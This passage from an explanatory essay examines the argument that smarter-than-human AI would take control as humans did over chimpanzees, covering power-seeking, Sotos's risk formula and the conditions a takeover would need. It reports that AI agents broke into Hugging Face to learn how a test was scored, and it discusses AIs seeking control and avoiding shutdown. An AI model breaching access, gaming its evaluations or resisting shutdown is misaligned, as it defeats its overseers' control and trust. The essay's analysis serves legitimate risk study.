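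The usual reply is that AI would not start where Alice did. Developers train AI models on far more human writing than anyone could read. Training a human expert takes 20 or 30 years, whereas copying an AI takes seconds or minutes once someone has the computers to run it. Copies can also share what they discover, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did through a message board. Grace accepts much of this. She guesses that AI will easily beat humans at taking in recorded knowledge and at coordinating, which would put it in a better position than its individual intelligence suggests.

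Tacit knowledge is harder for a machine to collect, and a factory contains solutions that even its owner may be unable to explain. AI also depends on what humans have already written. One person in the gjm discussion doubted that anyone could have trained a useful language model in 1950, even with today's computers and code, because there was no internet to train it on.

Another commenter argued that AI cannot be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees, because a species either accumulates knowledge or does not, and humans already do. On that view, only a difference in speed is left, but that might be enough. A third person imagined waking up for one day a month while everyone else lived normally, and expected to feel overwhelmed after a few such days. Someone in that position would have one day to respond to a month of other people's work.

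Grace also warns against comparing one AI with a whole society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. An AI somewhat cleverer than him would not have made the project quick either. Large numbers of AI copies might have replaced many of the scientists, but thinking alone could not have replaced the work of building and running huge plants, which occupied most of the workers.

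The culture objection therefore changes the first premise more than it refutes the argument. Humans gained control over chimpanzees because human minds can store knowledge, share it and act on it together. AI may come to do the same faster, but its power would depend on how many copies were running and what they could access, as well as on how intelligent each one was.

### Whether an AI would want control

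The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun accept that machines may become more intelligent than people, but they deny that such machines would try to take over. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, they compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal fight without making it want to. Natural selection gave animals an instinct to survive, and some species a drive to dominate, because those traits helped them leave offspring, but AI did not evolve this way. Male elephants often fight for dominance, while females live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Since the sexes hardly differ in intelligence, Zador and LeCun suspect that testosterone matters more than intelligence does.

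Elephants, chimpanzees and bonobos are good examples of how goals can be independent of cognitive ability. Nick Bostrom agrees with Zador and LeCun on this independence. *Superintelligence* uses it as a premise, called the "orthogonality thesis".

He and Carlsmith still see a danger because control is useful for many goals. A system whose goal was to cure a disease, win an election or make a company rich could use more money and computing power, and would succeed more easily if nobody could switch it off. It might therefore seek control without having any instinct for it. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not resist the cleanup.

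Grace replies that usefulness is not enough, because taking over the world is also extremely difficult. She would like a good romance, and admits that ruling the universe might help, but it is a ridiculous way to go about finding one. Whether control is worth seeking depends on the chance of success and on what the agent could get without it. Suppose, with invented values, that an AI achieves 60% of its goal by working normally, would achieve all of it if it took control, and would achieve nothing if it tried and failed. The attempt makes sense only if its chance of success, p, satisfies

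$$p \times 100 > 60$$

An AI that would cooperate if it had a 1% chance of success might not if it had an 80% chance. This calculation assumes that the AI consistently does whatever best serves one goal. Grace thinks that people may prefer systems with short-term aims, or systems that follow rules and don't look for every opportunity.

The mathematical evidence is also inconclusive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) cites a 2021 paper by Turner and colleagues, which showed that in some mathematical models the best strategies tend to keep options open or gain power. That does not show that a trained system will follow such a strategy. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how a test was scored. This is some evidence that AI can seize access for an ordinary goal, but the break-in fell far short of seeking control over people.

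Zador and LeCun also write that intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it, which assumes that people can set those goals accurately. Carlsmith thinks the most important weakness in the comparison is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas humans will control much of how they build AI, though he adds that this control may not be good enough. Grace is more hopeful because image generators learned from examples to draw convincing faces and very rarely leave out a nose, so she thinks AI might learn human values about as well. A reader of her essay objected that anyone can see whether a face looks right, while values are much harder to check.

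### How much intelligence is worth

Even an AI that wanted control might not gain enough of an advantage from its intelligence to take it. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130, higher than that of about 98% of the population, earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major political force. Some tasks also leave little room for improvement. No machine can beat a competent person at noughts and crosses, and even a brilliant forecaster could not predict the weather far into the future, because small errors grow too fast.

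Some people answer that humans are too alike for such comparisons to mean much, and that a superintelligence would be much further ahead of us than the cleverest human is of the average one. Grace doubts that the human range is so narrow. Computers reached the level of human amateurs at chess in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997. But chess is only one skill, and progress in other fields has been much faster. Her salary figures also don't show what would happen beyond the human range, which is what matters for superintelligence.

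Grace makes a stronger point about resources. She knows of no reason why an advantage in intelligence must eventually beat a head start in money, allies and legal rights. Suppose an AI controls 1% as much wealth as its human rivals, and that its wealth grows by 30% a year and theirs by 3%. It catches up in about 20 years, though its rivals may stop trading with it long before then. If everything it earns goes to its owner, it never catches up. These growth rates are invented, but the example shows why it matters who keeps the AI's earnings.

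People with good software may also remain nearly as capable as AI agents. Grace notes that the fair comparison is between an AI agent and humans with the latest AI tools, and that many employers would choose the humans, whom they trust more. In 2022, she could imagine most customers wanting AI that simply turned one thing into another, such as a description into a picture. Companies have since put a great deal of effort into agents, so that possibility now seems less reassuring.

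Grace also applies the whole argument to corporations. A large company can do far more than any individual, pursues goals that differ from the public's, and benefits from gaining power. By the same reasoning, corporations should have taken control of the future from humans, and most people don't think they have. Carlsmith replies that companies still consist of humans, whose abilities limit them and whose values guide them. This difference is real, but it supports Grace's criticism of the simple argument. If companies remain under control because people inside them can refuse orders, then greater intelligence alone doesn't determine who ends up in charge.

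### Sotos's calculation

Sotos accepts that a superintelligence might be able to end civilisation, but calculates that it would add very little to the danger from humans. He assumes that N people could each end civilisation, that they act independently, and that each has the same probability, P, of doing it in any given year. The chance that civilisation survives for y years is then

$$(1-P)^{Ny}$$

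Setting this equal to one half and solving for y gives the median survival time:

$$T = \frac{\ln 0.5}{N \ln(1-P)}$$

For 3,000 molecular biologists who each have a one in a million chance per year, T is 231 years. If a superintelligence arrives with the same P, N rises to 3,001 and T falls by 28 days. This reduction in T is almost exactly proportional to 1/N², so it shrinks quickly as more people gain the ability.

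A superintelligence might of course be much more dangerous than a biologist. Sotos mentions a 2008 survey in which experts gave a 5% chance that one would kill a billion people before 2100. To be generous to the other side, he raises this to 5% every year, or 50,000 times the biologists' figure. He does not give the resulting median, but it follows from adding up the risks. The 3,000 biologists contribute 0.003 a year between them and the superintelligence contributes −ln 0.95, or about 0.051:

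$$T = \frac{0.693}{0.003 + 0.051} \approx 13 \text{ years}$$

The same newcomer that cost civilisation 28 days now costs it about 218 years. The table repeats the calculation for larger numbers of people.

| People able to end civilisation | Median survival without a superintelligence | Loss if the superintelligence has the same P | Median survival if its P is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 231 years | 28 days | 13 years |
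| 30,000 | 23 years | Under 7 hours | 8.5 years |
| 180,000 | 3.9 years | 11 minutes | 3 years |

Sotos would prefer the bottom row. About 180,000 people published at least five papers involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and he uses them as a rough count of those who might be able to make a civilisation-ending plague. With so many dangerous humans, even a very hostile superintelligence makes little difference. But publishing five papers doesn't show that someone could end civilisation, and Aum Shinrikyo's trained scientists struggled with much smaller ambitions. Sotos calls this part speculative and considers that money might be the real limit. Counting only the 2,755 people and families who then had at least a billion dollars, he gets a median of 251 years until civilisation ends. He calculates that this would fall to 4.2 years if just one of them had a 15% yearly chance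 of ending it, so one unusual actor can outweigh thousands of others.

P for the superintelligence matters just as much, and nobody knows its value. Spreading the survey's 5% evenly over the 92 years to 2100 gives about 0.00056 a year, which would cut the 231 years to 195. Depending on the inputs, the formula can therefore make a superintelligence a trivial danger, a moderate one or by far the greatest one.

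Sotos also argues that the more likely humans are to end civilisation themselves, the less risk a superintelligence can add. If humans already had a 99% chance of ending civilisation within 20 years, a superintelligence could add at most one percentage point. This is true, but his 3,000 biologists together have only a 6% chance of ending civilisation in that time. Adding a superintelligence with a 5% chance per year (P = 0.05) would raise the total to 66%.

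The formula also treats every actor as independent and every P as fixed. An AI that taught others how to make a plague would increase N without attacking anyone. Raising the number of capable people from 3,000 to 30,000 would cut the median from 231 years to 23. Sotos worries about such help in the second half of his essay. He attributes it to "savants", programs that beat humans in only one or a few fields, but a superintelligence could give it too.

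A superintelligence could also invent new ways to cause harm. Sotos lists this among its possible means, but thinks it would not need new inventions as long as people leave existing weapons and laboratories poorly protected. If people secured these, as he advises, inventions would matter more.

His argument about timing does not depend on equal values of P. He expects dangerous biological software to arrive before superintelligence, because a superintelligence must be excellent at biology and at nearly everything else. That is a good reason to protect laboratories now, but a larger danger could still come later. The calculation also counts only the end of civilisation as a loss, so it leaves out the outcome most like the position of chimpanzees, in which humans survive in comfort under the control of an AI.

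### What else a takeover would require

Sienicki and Sienicki (8 October 2026) reject the direct inference from advanced intelligence to human extinction. They examine five separate properties that could let an AI system cause a catastrophe by its own actions, and stress that some kinds of disaster do not require all five.

| Property | What it covers | How harm might happen without much of it |
|---|---|---|
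| Capability | How well the system performs the relevant tasks | A narrow skill is enough if the system controls something important |
| Autonomy | How far it chooses and carries out steps without approval | A person with harmful aims uses its answers |
| Access | The tools, networks and people through which it can affect the world | It has no tools of its own, but people act on what it writes |
| Persistence | How long its activity continues, for example through memory or repeated runs | One brief action has lasting effects |
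| Strategic competence | How well it anticipates opposition and changes its plans | A serious accident happens with nobody opposing it |

The chimpanzee argument is only about intelligence, which covers capability and strategic competence. Autonomy and access depend largely on what people allow, at least at first. Sienicki and Sienicki add that, for this kind of disaster, the system's behaviour must also depart from what its designers intended and the safeguards must be too weak to stop it. They write all this as a function but give no formula or scale, so an inspector could use it to decide what to look for but not to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

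They also separate three outcomes that people often treat as one: the death of every human, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Extinction is the hardest to argue for. People live all over the world and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so an AI that destroyed the global economy would still need another way to kill the survivors. The chimpanzee comparison supports at most the third outcome, since humans control the fate of chimpanzees but have not wiped them out.

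Allowing for the objections, a more defensible version of the argument would be:

1. Minds that accumulate knowledge and act together can gain control over those that cannot keep up.
2. AI may come to do both much faster than humans.
3. If such an AI also had broad access to the world, aims that conflicted with ours and no effective safeguards against it, it could take control from us.

The first step has only one clear example, the one already discussed. Some evidence supports the second, since AI agents already share discoveries and divide up work, though not yet on a scale close to that of a society. The third depends on conditions that people can still change, by limiting what an AI can reach or refusing to run one they cannot check.

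Carlsmith builds his own case from six conditional steps and uses the comparison with chimpanzees only as support. In 2021 he estimated the chance that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2070 at about 5%, a figure he called subjective and highly unstable. The following year he raised it to more than 10%.
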